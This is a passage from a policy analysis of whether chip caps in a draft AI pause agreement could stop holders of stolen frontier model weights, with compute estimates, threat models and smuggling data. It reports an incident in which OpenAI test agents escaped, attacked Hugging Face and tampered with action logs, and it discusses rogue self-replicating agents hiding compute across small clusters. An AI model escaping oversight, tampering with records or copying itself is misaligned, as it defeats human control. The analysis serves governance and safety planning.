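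Dugan also calculates that six B300s, the newest chips, would be enough to hold K3 for one user. He considers this impractical because the usual software splits each layer of the model evenly over two, four or eight chips, and cloud companies rent them singly or in eights. But an owner who accepted slower answers could put whole layers on each chip instead. Six B300s have the computing power of about 14 H100s, so they would have fallen below the draft agreement's original threshold of 16 H100s. Their 1,728 gigabytes of memory put them over the 1,280-gigabyte limit that MIRI added in April 2026.

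### What compression saves and what it costs

Unlike most models, K3 loses no quality at 4 bits per weight, because Moonshot rounded the weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training and the model learned to work with the rounded values. The 1.56-terabyte release is therefore the full-quality model, and compressing it further reduces its quality.

Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, offers K3 in a "2-bit" version of 861 gigabytes and a "1-bit" version of 594 gigabytes. The files actually average about 2.5 and 1.7 bits per weight. Unsloth puts their "top-1 accuracy" at about 90% and 79%, which is presumably how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's.

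Many of the mismatches, which occur on one token in five, are harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. The mismatch rate is also weak evidence of whether the model can still finish a task that takes hours, where small errors can build up. Unsloth ran the 1-bit version on four B200s at 36 tokens a second and compared it with the original K3 and two closed models on a single prompt, which asked for an animation of a bursting aquarium. This test shows little more than that the compressed model still works.

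qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* goes slightly further, offering a version of about 580 gigabytes and another of about 540 that leaves out 64 of the 896 experts. Both ran on a single server with eight H100s and two terabytes of ordinary memory. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.92 and 1.96, a difference within the margin of error. So removing 7% of the experts did little visible damage, at least on the test text.

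K3 even runs on desktop computers. MindStudio describes four linked Apple Mac Studios, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, running an 817-gigabyte version with all its experts. They generated about 14.7 tokens a second, or 1.3 million a day, which is close to a million English words. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling tested a similar but smaller stack with 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, which cost just under $40,000.

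The table compares these machines with the draft agreement's two limits, 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The H100-equivalents are estimates based on the chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic.

| Hardware | Version of K3 | H100-equivalents | High-bandwidth memory | Registration required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Full, 1,560 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB | Yes |
| 16 B200s | Full, 1,560 GB | 36 | 2,880 GB | Yes |
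| 8 B300s | Full, 1,560 GB | 18 | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 4 B200s | Compressed, 594 GB | 9 | 720 GB | No |
| 8 H100s and ordinary memory | Compressed, 580 GB | 8 | 640 GB | No |
| 4 Mac Studios | Compressed, 817 GB | Under 1 | None | No |

Only the full-quality setups need registration, so a small group could already run a K3 somewhat damaged by compression without telling anyone. With 16 H100s, it could use the better 2-bit version and still have about 400 gigabytes left for the copies' records of their text. Such a cluster therefore seems able in principle to reach the calculated output of up to half a billion tokens a day, though nobody in these examples came near it.

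Even a threshold low enough to cover the server with eight H100s would miss the Macs, because the rule counts only high-bandwidth memory, which they don't have. If the rule also counted ordinary memory, it would cover many servers that have nothing to do with AI.

Some people even run models that don't fit in their computer's memory. Willison reported in March 2026 that a user had run Kimi K2.5, the trillion-weight predecessor of K3, on a MacBook with 96 gigabytes of memory. The program reads the experts for each token from disk. The 1-bit version of K3 needs about 22 gigabytes of weights per token. If the program could reuse none of them, a laptop disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take about three seconds per token and produce some 28,000 tokens a day. That is enough for a few long answers, and no plausible hardware rule could prevent this kind of use.

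### How large are the closed models?

K3 is a useful guide to stolen frontier weights only if closed frontier models are about the same size, and developers rarely publish how many weights those models have. The data behind Epoch AI's comparison of small and large models list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, an estimate OpenAI has never confirmed. Elon Musk said in a November 2025 interview that xAI's Grok 4 had 3 trillion weights and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

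Suppose a stolen model has 6 trillion weights and takes up as much space per weight as K3. At full quality it needs 3.3 terabytes, which would fill 12 B300s with the weights alone. In practice the holder would want two eight-chip machines. Compressed as severely as Unsloth's 1-bit K3, the model would still take up about 1,270 of the 1,280 gigabytes allowed to unregistered users. So the memory limit would start to constrain them at about twice K3's size. For smaller models, it only forces them to accept lower quality or slower memory.

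### Frontier performance on a gaming card

Anyone setting a hardware limit has to account for how quickly small models improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory.

Epoch AI first calculated that the largest model that fits on such a card at 4 bits per weight, with room for about 8,000 tokens of text, has about 40 billion weights, or 28 billion for the previous generation. It then took the best open models below those sizes, fitted a straight line to their scores over time, and did the same for the best models of any kind. The lag is the average time between the two lines. It was 6.3 months on a combined index of many tests, a little over 7 on two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where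 people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

The lag is longest on LM Arena, which has its own flaws but is the measure developers can least easily prepare for by training on similar questions. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also allows only 8,000 tokens, which is tight because reasoning models often write 20,000. On the other hand, it leaves out larger models that keep some of their weights in ordinary memory.

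The data end in August 2025, but Epoch AI's 2026 scores on its Capabilities Index allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion weights, few enough to run on the same card, and scored 144.9. Among the leading closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 that April. This puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, at the slow end of the earlier range. The estimate rests on one model, whose score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151.

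For open models of any size, the gap is shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model has to outscore the older leader, the average rises to six months. The true gap may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models. The period ended two months before K3.

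A pause would interrupt much of this catching up. The draft agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, and most of its estimates for other leading open models of the past year are above 4 × 10^24. Small models are harder to stop. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in the gaming-card study, uses about 3.3 billion weights per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would require approval for a run of that size but would not ban it. Whoever grants approvals would have to decide whether a model that fits on a gaming card is itself a danger.

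### Falling prices

Prices have fallen even faster than hardware requirements. Epoch AI calculated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score and the test, with a median of about 50. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for K3, which is a far better model.

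Running K3 can cost much less than its price. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens a second per chip in August 2026, at a cost of $0.10 per million tokens for the largest cloud companies. The test used coding agents, which read far more than they write and can reuse much of their earlier work, so each written token probably costs much more.

The cost per task falls by less than the price per token, because models now write more tokens for each task. Epoch AI's earlier work found that average output length was growing fivefold a year for reasoning models and about twofold for others. Even so, cost is becoming a weaker barrier for a company or criminal organisation that wants to run thousands of copies.

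### Why a stolen model shrinks more slowly

The trends above describe new, small models reaching the level of old, large ones. They are not evidence that any stolen model will soon run on a gaming card. K3's weights took up 1.56 terabytes in July 2026, and that file will be the same size in 2031. Most of the fall in prices also comes from developers reaching a given score with ever smaller models. Someone who holds one particular set of weights benefits only from better chips, better software and compression.

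The 594-gigabyte version of K3 would fill 19 of the gaming cards in Epoch AI's study. It already stores only 1.7 bits per weight, so there isn't much left to cut by lowering precision, though better methods may reduce the damage to the model at that size. Removing experts can save more memory, but at some point it removes ones the holder needs.

Software can make the same weights run much faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one step. With a published draft model, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 GB300 chips. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step in coding and 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to predict. The method helps most when the chips serve few copies and have spare computing capacity, so it helps a small group more than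 a state running its chips at full load.

The remaining way to shrink a stolen model is distillation, which means training a smaller model on its answers. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples. R1 has 671 billion weights and scored about 71% on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which K3 scored 93.5%. In Epoch AI's data, an Alibaba model with 33 billion weights scored 47% on the same questions, and the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62%. The distilled version therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap with R1 at one-twentieth of its size.

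A small group could do this. If each of 800,000 examples is 10,000 tokens long (an assumption), the stolen model has to generate 8 billion tokens, which takes 16 days at half a billion a day. Training a model with 33 billion weights on two passes through the examples takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft's reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP. On 16 H100s, that training would take about six days. The trained model would run on one gaming graphics card, and the group could pass it on to anyone.

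But the distilled model would be a different and weaker one. Distillation works well for skills that show in the answers, such as solving one type of mathematics problem, but less well for broad knowledge, which a small model has no room to store. A score on science questions also doesn't show whether the small model can carry out a long project. Distillation could therefore put a narrow dangerous skill beyond the reach of any hardware limit within weeks, but a holder who wants a model that can do months of research without help probably still needs the full model and the machines to run it.

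A larger holder can instead improve the weights at their original size. Moonshot did so with K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 whose weights it released in early November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 56% to 61% on the company's own test of long coding tasks and attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning. The model is the same size as K3 and uses as many weights per token, so anyone who could run K3 can run K3.1 Pro. Huawei has announced support for running it on two generations of its own AI systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A limit on inference hardware that covered only American chips would miss those machines.

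## Threat modelling: which dangers need many chips and which need few

Four desktop computers are enough to run a compressed version of K3, so a hardware limit helps against a given harm only if causing that harm takes more chips than the model's holder can get. Some of the worst things a person could do with a dangerous model take very little computing.

A rough conversion between tokens and skilled work helps in comparing harms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day, because models wrote about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. It allows for a tenfold error in either direction. At this rate, the half a billion tokens a day that a small group might get from 16 H100s equal 1,000 days of skilled work, with a range of 100 to 10,000. This estimate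 holds only if the model is as good as a skilled person at the task. It also leaves out the text the model has to read, which could reduce the total severalfold.

### Advice and break-ins

Expert advice takes the least compute. Suppose a would-be attacker asks 100 questions and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each. One copy running at 50 tokens a second would finish all 2 million tokens in about 11 hours, and the four Mac Studios would take a day and a half. Preventing this would require a limit so strict that people could not own computers.

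Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's study of weight security, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that this sort of abuse worried him most, because a stolen model stays just as useful for it after better ones come out. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that stolen weights will matter less, but he makes an exception for such cases because inference scaling lets weaker models reach a dangerous level on a few important questions. The attacker still has to obtain materials and do the physical work, and controls on those seem more promising than controls on chips.

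There seems to be no published measurement of how many tokens a serious network break-in takes. Suppose it would occupy ten skilled people for three months, or about 600 working days in total. At Chan and colleagues' rate, that is 300 million tokens, with a range from 30 million to 3 billion. Sixteen H100s could generate 300 million tokens in about 14 hours and 3 billion in six days. The steps must be done in order, which slows the work, but a single copy of the model generates one person's three-month share in a week. The Mac Studios would need about eight months for the whole job. A very low hardware limit might therefore delay a break-in, but a threshold of 16 H100s would not.

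The escape from OpenAI's testing environment in July 2026, which ended in an attack on Hugging Face, involved far more copies. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests, according to Chan and colleagues. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. At 50 tokens a second each, 1,200 copies generate 5.2 billion tokens a day, ten times as many as the small group could. But OpenAI had chosen the number of agents for its tests, so it is poor evidence of how many the attack needed.

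Compute limits start to matter when someone wants to attack many targets at once. A thousand operations of the size assumed above would take 300 billion tokens. The small group would need 600 days to generate them, while an organisation with 1,000 H100s would need about four.

### Fraud on old chips

Puri (2026) found in *Small models, big threats* that fraud needs little computing, even though a fraudster earns more by reaching more people. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected historical cases of disinformation, tailored phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, and broke each one down into the texts, images and recordings that a model would have to generate. Puri then measured the computing for each item on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. To get a range, Puri ran many simulations that randomly varied the uncertain details of each campaign, such as the length of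 the messages and the size of model required.

Much of the estimated range for every campaign fell within the capacity of one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip. The capacity of ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri notes that such a cluster costs only thousands of dollars second-hand. The cluster has about as much computing power as 1.3 H100s, less than a tenth of the draft agreement's registration threshold.

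Lowering the threshold that far would affect many legitimate users. Puri also measured how much computing ordinary work takes, including protein structure prediction and training recommendation systems, and every task took more than any of the campaigns.

All of this assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for the job, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. The evidence is fairly direct for short political messages. In one experiment that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion weights were as persuasive as many larger ones. The evidence is weaker for phishing emails because the experiment used Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri connects that result to small models by noting that several of them have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public vote on which answers people prefer. The assumption looks safer now than when Puri made it, because models that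 run on a single gaming card trail the frontier by about a year.

The historical cases also limit what the simulation can show. The campaign around the Brexit referendum consisted of some 50,000 to 100,000 posts, but someone with a language model might try to hold a personal conversation with everyone in a large country. Conversations of 10,000 tokens each with 100 million people would take a trillion tokens. With a stolen model of K3's size, the small group would need more than five years to do this, and an organisation with 1,000 H100s would need 12 days.

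But the small group doesn't have to use the stolen model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which anyone can download, could in principle write a trillion tokens on the same 16 chips in under a month. So a cap would stop mass fraud only if the stolen model were so much more convincing in long conversations that small models were no substitute. The persuasion experiment tested single messages, so it can't settle that.

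Puri accepts that limits on computing would help against harms that grow directly with scale, such as mass surveillance and automated drone swarms. Governments are the most likely to attempt either, and among those who might hold the weights, states with their own data centres are the hardest for a cap to stop.

### Automated research needs chips twice

Escaped weights threaten the pause itself if the model can do AI research. The research labour alone would take little compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, enough to match the work of about 20 million researchers if its models were experts. By the same arithmetic, the small group could run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, not far below the thousands of staff at a leading lab.

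Those researchers would mostly be waiting for experiments. Testing a new training method requires training one model with it and another without it, then comparing them. Most ideas fail, and some that work in a small model make no difference in a large one, so labs repeat promising tests at larger sizes before risking a full training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. At the Chinese company MiniMax, the share is about 12%, excluding final runs for its video models. The economic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computing for experiments and for inference as separate inputs, and a shortage of either can hold up progress.

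*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how the leading AI company in the scenario *AI 2027* might divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Dean labels the division a best guess rather than an informed forecast. In early 2027, the imaginary company runs about 300,000 copies on 400,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of its total, and uses another 14% for experiments. By the end of the year, experiments take 35%, while the share for running the researchers stays at 6% because additional researchers would have no computing left for experiments. Dean gets fewer copies per chip than the K3 example because the model he assumes uses about 100 times as many weights per token.

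The small group can't copy that division. At 3 bits per weight, a model of K3's size fills 14 of the group's 16 H100s. The group could alternate between running the model and running its experiments. Or it could fit the most heavily compressed version onto eight chips and keep the other eight free for experiments.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware behind each from the original papers. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would need three and a half hours to repeat all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They would need a little over two days for FlashAttention, a faster way of doing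 part of the transformer's arithmetic. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computing to test, mainly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result.

Barnett concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, but that conclusion is about caps that apply to everyone. Many teams made those 36 improvements over several years, while one group with eight chips would have to run every test itself. That includes the failed tests, which Barnett could not count because researchers rarely publish them. On the other hand, people with few chips would learn to design experiments that need less computing.

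The requirements are also rising. If the trends that Barnett measured continue to 2028, a typical improvement will take about 1,000 H100s, and one that needs substantial computing will take experiments totalling 10^24 FLOP. Those experiments would take five years on 16 H100s, or a month on 1,000.

It is unclear how far clever researchers could make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour substitutes for computing very well in its basic model, but hardly at all in a model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers expected experiments to become the bottleneck,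 but thought that AI labour could probably get significantly more out of each one. The sample is small, and the researchers were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced.

The mathematics of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, depends on the same question. In Chan and colleagues' model, the quality of AI software, A, improves at the rate

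dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour, λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. Central estimates of λ/β from three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though the uncertainty includes values below 1. With the average values of λ and β, progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

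The equation contains no term for computing. The historical data also come from years when labs were adding chips quickly, and Chan and colleagues expect the ratio to be lower when the stock of chips is fixed or grows slowly. An effective hardware limit would put a thief in that position. It would probably not stop a small group from finding minor improvements, which the group could pass on to someone with more chips. A company with 1,000 H100s is much more worrying, since it would in theory have the labour of up to 160,000 researchers and enough hardware for a typical 2028 experiment. For automated research, then, the range worth controlling seems to lie somewhere between 16 and 1,000 chips, and a state with 50,000 is beyond any such limit.

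### Models that run themselves

A model running without human control needs machines that can hold its weights, and money to pay for them. METR studied this danger, which it called rogue replication, in November 2024 and found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. It calculated that they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking over 5% of business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying them. However, 5% of the $2.9 billion in losses that the FBI reported for 2023, a figure Puri cites, is only $145 million. METR also thought that the agents could buy gaming cards from ordinary shops and hide most of their computing by spreading it over many small clusters.

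The first copy needs an eight-chip machine, but that machine can handle 40 to 600 requests at once, so further copies add little cost until it is full. At DigitalOcean's prices, an income of $145 million a year would rent about 430 of these machines, enough for roughly 17,000 to 260,000 copies. To earn that much, the agents would first have to out-compete human fraudsters, and banks would presumably react.

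A threshold on cluster size would barely affect a population of AI agents copying themselves across scattered machines, because the copies need to exchange little data. Limits on buying and renting chips would matter more, because the agents would need more machines to keep multiplying. Scattered machines are also badly suited to large experiments, so the agents might multiply much faster than they could improve themselves.

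Most of the evidence since METR's analysis is about whether models would behave this way, not how much hardware they would need. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to tamper with records of their actions, but they were running on OpenAI's chips. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developer's machines and form networks that are hard to contain. Even a small population would be dangerous if it used its computing for a harm that needs few chips, such as planning a single attack.

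### Is a small thief harmless?

Some participants in the debate over securing AI models think that a small actor with stolen weights is not very dangerous. They argue that serious use would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, which nobody could hide. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 per H100, $300 million buys 10,000 chips, which draw around 10 megawatts. Rodriguez and Cox, describing a proposed deal between the United States and China, report that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that owners could be required to declare. Dean forecast a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents for 2026, so the remaining 1% would be 400,000, though presumably scattered among many owners.

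Nevo, by contrast, called the cost of inference negligible once someone has the weights. The two views are about different amounts of use. At his figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, the 300-million-token break-in costs $1,500, while a million artificial researchers cost $2.5 million a day, or about $900 million a year, before any experiments. So the argument that thieves with few chips are harmless holds for large-scale research, mass surveillance and thousands of simultaneous attacks with a frontier model, but not for expert advice, single break-ins or fraud on the scale of past campaigns. Even where it holds, the size of the thief's own cluster stops mattering if he sells or publishes the weights.

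The argument is also weaker during a pause. Rodriguez and Cox argue that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects that the deal would allow. If a pause stops the open projects, a secret one needs only to keep making progress, and it may have years to do so.

Except for past fraud campaigns, the table assumes a stolen model about the size of K3. The token counts are rough estimates from the examples above.

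| Harm | Rough inference need | Could a cap on chips bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice to an attacker | A few million tokens; one copy for hours | No |
| A single cyber operation | 30 million to 3 billion tokens; 16 H100s for hours to days | Only a cap far below 16 H100s, and it would mostly cause delay |
| Fraud or disinformation on the scale of past campaigns | At most ten V100s, using small models | No, without also stopping ordinary research and business |
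| A thousand cyber operations at once | 300 billion tokens; 1,000 H100s for four days | Yes, for a small group; for a company if it cannot get the chips |
| Fraud against a whole country | A trillion tokens; 1,000 H100s for 12 days | Only if small published models are not convincing enough |
| Automated AI research | 16 H100s for up to 1,000 researchers, plus chips for experiments, perhaps 1,000 by 2028 | Probably, for a small group; for a company if it cannot get the chips; not for a state |
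| A model running and copying itself | One machine that can hold the weights, then one more for every 40 to 600 copies | Not through cluster size; limits on sales and rentals could slow its growth |

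## The record of chip controls: can hardware be kept from whoever holds the weights?

A cap on chips could stop a small group or a company from automating AI research with a stolen model only if governments can keep chips away from people who want them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence on whether governments can do this.

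### Forms of a hardware limit

Export controls are the most familiar form of chip control. A government forbids companies to sell chips above a certain performance to certain countries, or requires a licence for each sale. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members of the pause would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside it, and would normally approve chip sales among themselves. Such a rule works against states, but it doesn't stop a thief who lives in a member country from buying chips there.

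The draft relies on a register of chips for owners covered by the agreement. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility, and list the chips by type, number, location and, where possible, serial number. Members would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken or discarded chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

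Inspectors can only check the clusters they know about. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors therefore might not find the company with 1,000 chips, and would probably miss the small group. To catch small clusters, the draft mostly relies on whistleblowers and on "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip, but decided against it because they expect few chips to remain outside the registered clusters.

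Governments could also cap how many chips one owner may hold, even in monitored facilities. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This concentration makes most of a chip register easy to fill in, but an ownership cap would mainly restrict companies that buy chips to rent them out. It would not stop someone who stole the weights and rented chips to run them, unless cloud companies also checked their customers.

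### Cutting compute after a leak

Governments could keep these limits fixed for the whole pause or tighten them when weights escape. A September 2026 proposal would tighten them, using an idea from nuclear arms control called breakout time. This is how long a rule-breaker would need to get from what the rules permit to something gravely dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. The AI proposal aims for two to three years, so that even a bad estimate would probably leave governments one year to notice and react.

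Breakout time depends partly on the best model available, because better models speed up research on their successors. It also depends on how many chips the rule-breaker has. A pause that permits a stronger model might therefore have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. If someone publishes a model above the permitted level, everyone can start from that stronger model, and the authority would lower the number of chips any one owner may hold to restore the breakout time.

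This makes sense for automated research, which needs many chips for experiments. But nobody has measured how many chips a given improvement in models is equivalent to, so the authority would have to guess how large a cut to make. The proposal also counts help with biological weapons as a grave danger. If the leaked model can already give that help, the breakout time is zero and no cut can restore it. The cut would also apply first to owners who obey the rules, while the thief's chips may not be on any register.

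The draft agreement already allows the head of its technical body to lower the cluster threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold. Members would then need time to find all the clusters between the old and new thresholds. The draft gives them 120 days for the original search, while downloading a model of K3's size takes a few hours.

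### Why a check for training misses a stolen model

Limiting the speed of connections between machines is a fairly simple way for inspectors to prevent training, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. For a model of K3's size, one full exchange of corrections to the weights is 5.6 terabytes, at two bytes per correction. At the draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second, each exchange would take half an hour, and a long training run needs many thousands of them. The same connection could carry about 195,000 tokens a second for inference.

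An inspector can have the fast cables between machines replaced with slow ones. The data centre can then still serve its customers but can no longer train large models efficiently. Slow cables are less effective against some training methods, in which machines exchange corrections less often, and the draft would ban research on those methods.

Slow cables don't stop someone from running a stolen model. Any data centre that can run a permitted chatbot can also run a stolen model of similar size, and its electricity use, heat and network traffic would probably look much the same. Inspectors have to know which model is running to tell authorised from unauthorised inference.

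One way to check whether chips are running a stolen model is to make operators declare all their work and then rerun a sample of it. If another model produced the original answers, the rerun should not match them. But inspectors would need access to the authorised weights and to what users typed, and the declarations would have to account for all of the chips' time. An operator with 50,000 chips who declared only 90% of the work would have the equivalent of 5,000 chips left for the stolen model. The draft allows foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence data centres, so these would be especially hard to check, and a state that had promised to delete a dangerous model could run it there.

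Even an authorised model could be doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, and they warn that the latter might become impossible as models improve. AI companies already look for customers who seek help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how many they catch and whether the same methods would work on more capable models.

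They write that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". This is one of their main reasons for wanting a pause before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run or that can automate much of AI development.

### A few chips among twenty million

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's total of 20 million. Both figures are already out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 production alone to add 23 million, so the stock has probably about doubled in a year.

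Even as a share of 20 million chips, the small group's 16 are less than one in a million, the company's 1,000 are one in 20,000, and the state's 50,000 are one in 400. If a register covered 99.9% of the 20 million, the 20,000 missing chips would still be enough for 1,250 small groups or 20 companies, though not for one state of that size. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about training. They reject monitoring only new chips because old chips, though they may soon be a small share of the total, are still numerous enough to be dangerous.

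### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and got about 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results are close, but both rest on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion.

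Two other estimates are in the same range. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the three estimates are not independent, because the analyst started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed the think tank's method of counting dealers.

The largest prosecution so far concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. They say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Journalists have raised similar questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations are unproven.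 In a smaller case, a plea deal describes 1,776 chips, mostly H100s, that apparently reached China.

For escaped weights, the size of a typical sale matters more than the total number of chips smuggled. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A college student reportedly smuggled six. This market could have served both a small group, which needs only 16 chips, and the company in the earlier examples, which needs 1,000. Large orders do attract more attention. A $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts those chips among those smuggled.

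Resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the small group would pay between $750,000 and $1 million for 16 H100s, instead of about $500,000. Some groups would give up at that price, but a successful criminal gang probably would not.

A pause might do better than current export controls. Selling chips that the United States has restricted is legal in China, but if China helped to lead the pause, it would have reasons to shut such dealers down. Members could also compare their customs records to find discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But even if better enforcement cut smuggling a hundredfold, about 6,600 smuggled chips would remain, enough for over 400 small groups or six companies.

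### What the rules let through

China has bought Nvidia chips legally as well as through smugglers. American export rules measured chips mainly by their computing speed, so they let Nvidia sell the H20 despite its large memory. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. That is about 1.5 million chips, though Epoch AI counts them as only 220,000 H100-equivalents. Seventeen H20s have enough memory for the full-quality K3, so China could have assembled more than 80,000 such sets. The controls of those years were therefore weak against anyone who wanted to run a model rather than train one.

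Governments also loosen their own controls. In January 2026 the United States began allowing H200 exports to China case by case. According to IFP, an American think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by then, three times the estimated number of smuggled H100-equivalents. In April it was still uncertain how the looser rules would affect shipments. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

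### Chips made in China

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026. Because each is much weaker than Nvidia's, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to make in quantity. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

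So export controls have greatly limited Chinese production. But even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times what the state in the examples has. The table compares each holder's needs with estimates of smuggling and Huawei's production.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Share of a world stock of 20 million | Number of such holders that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could supply | Time Huawei needs to make as many |
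|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 16 | 0.00008% | 41,000 | 10 minutes |
| Company or criminal organisation | 1,000 | 0.005% | 660 | 10 hours |
| State | 50,000 | 0.25% | 13 | 3 weeks |

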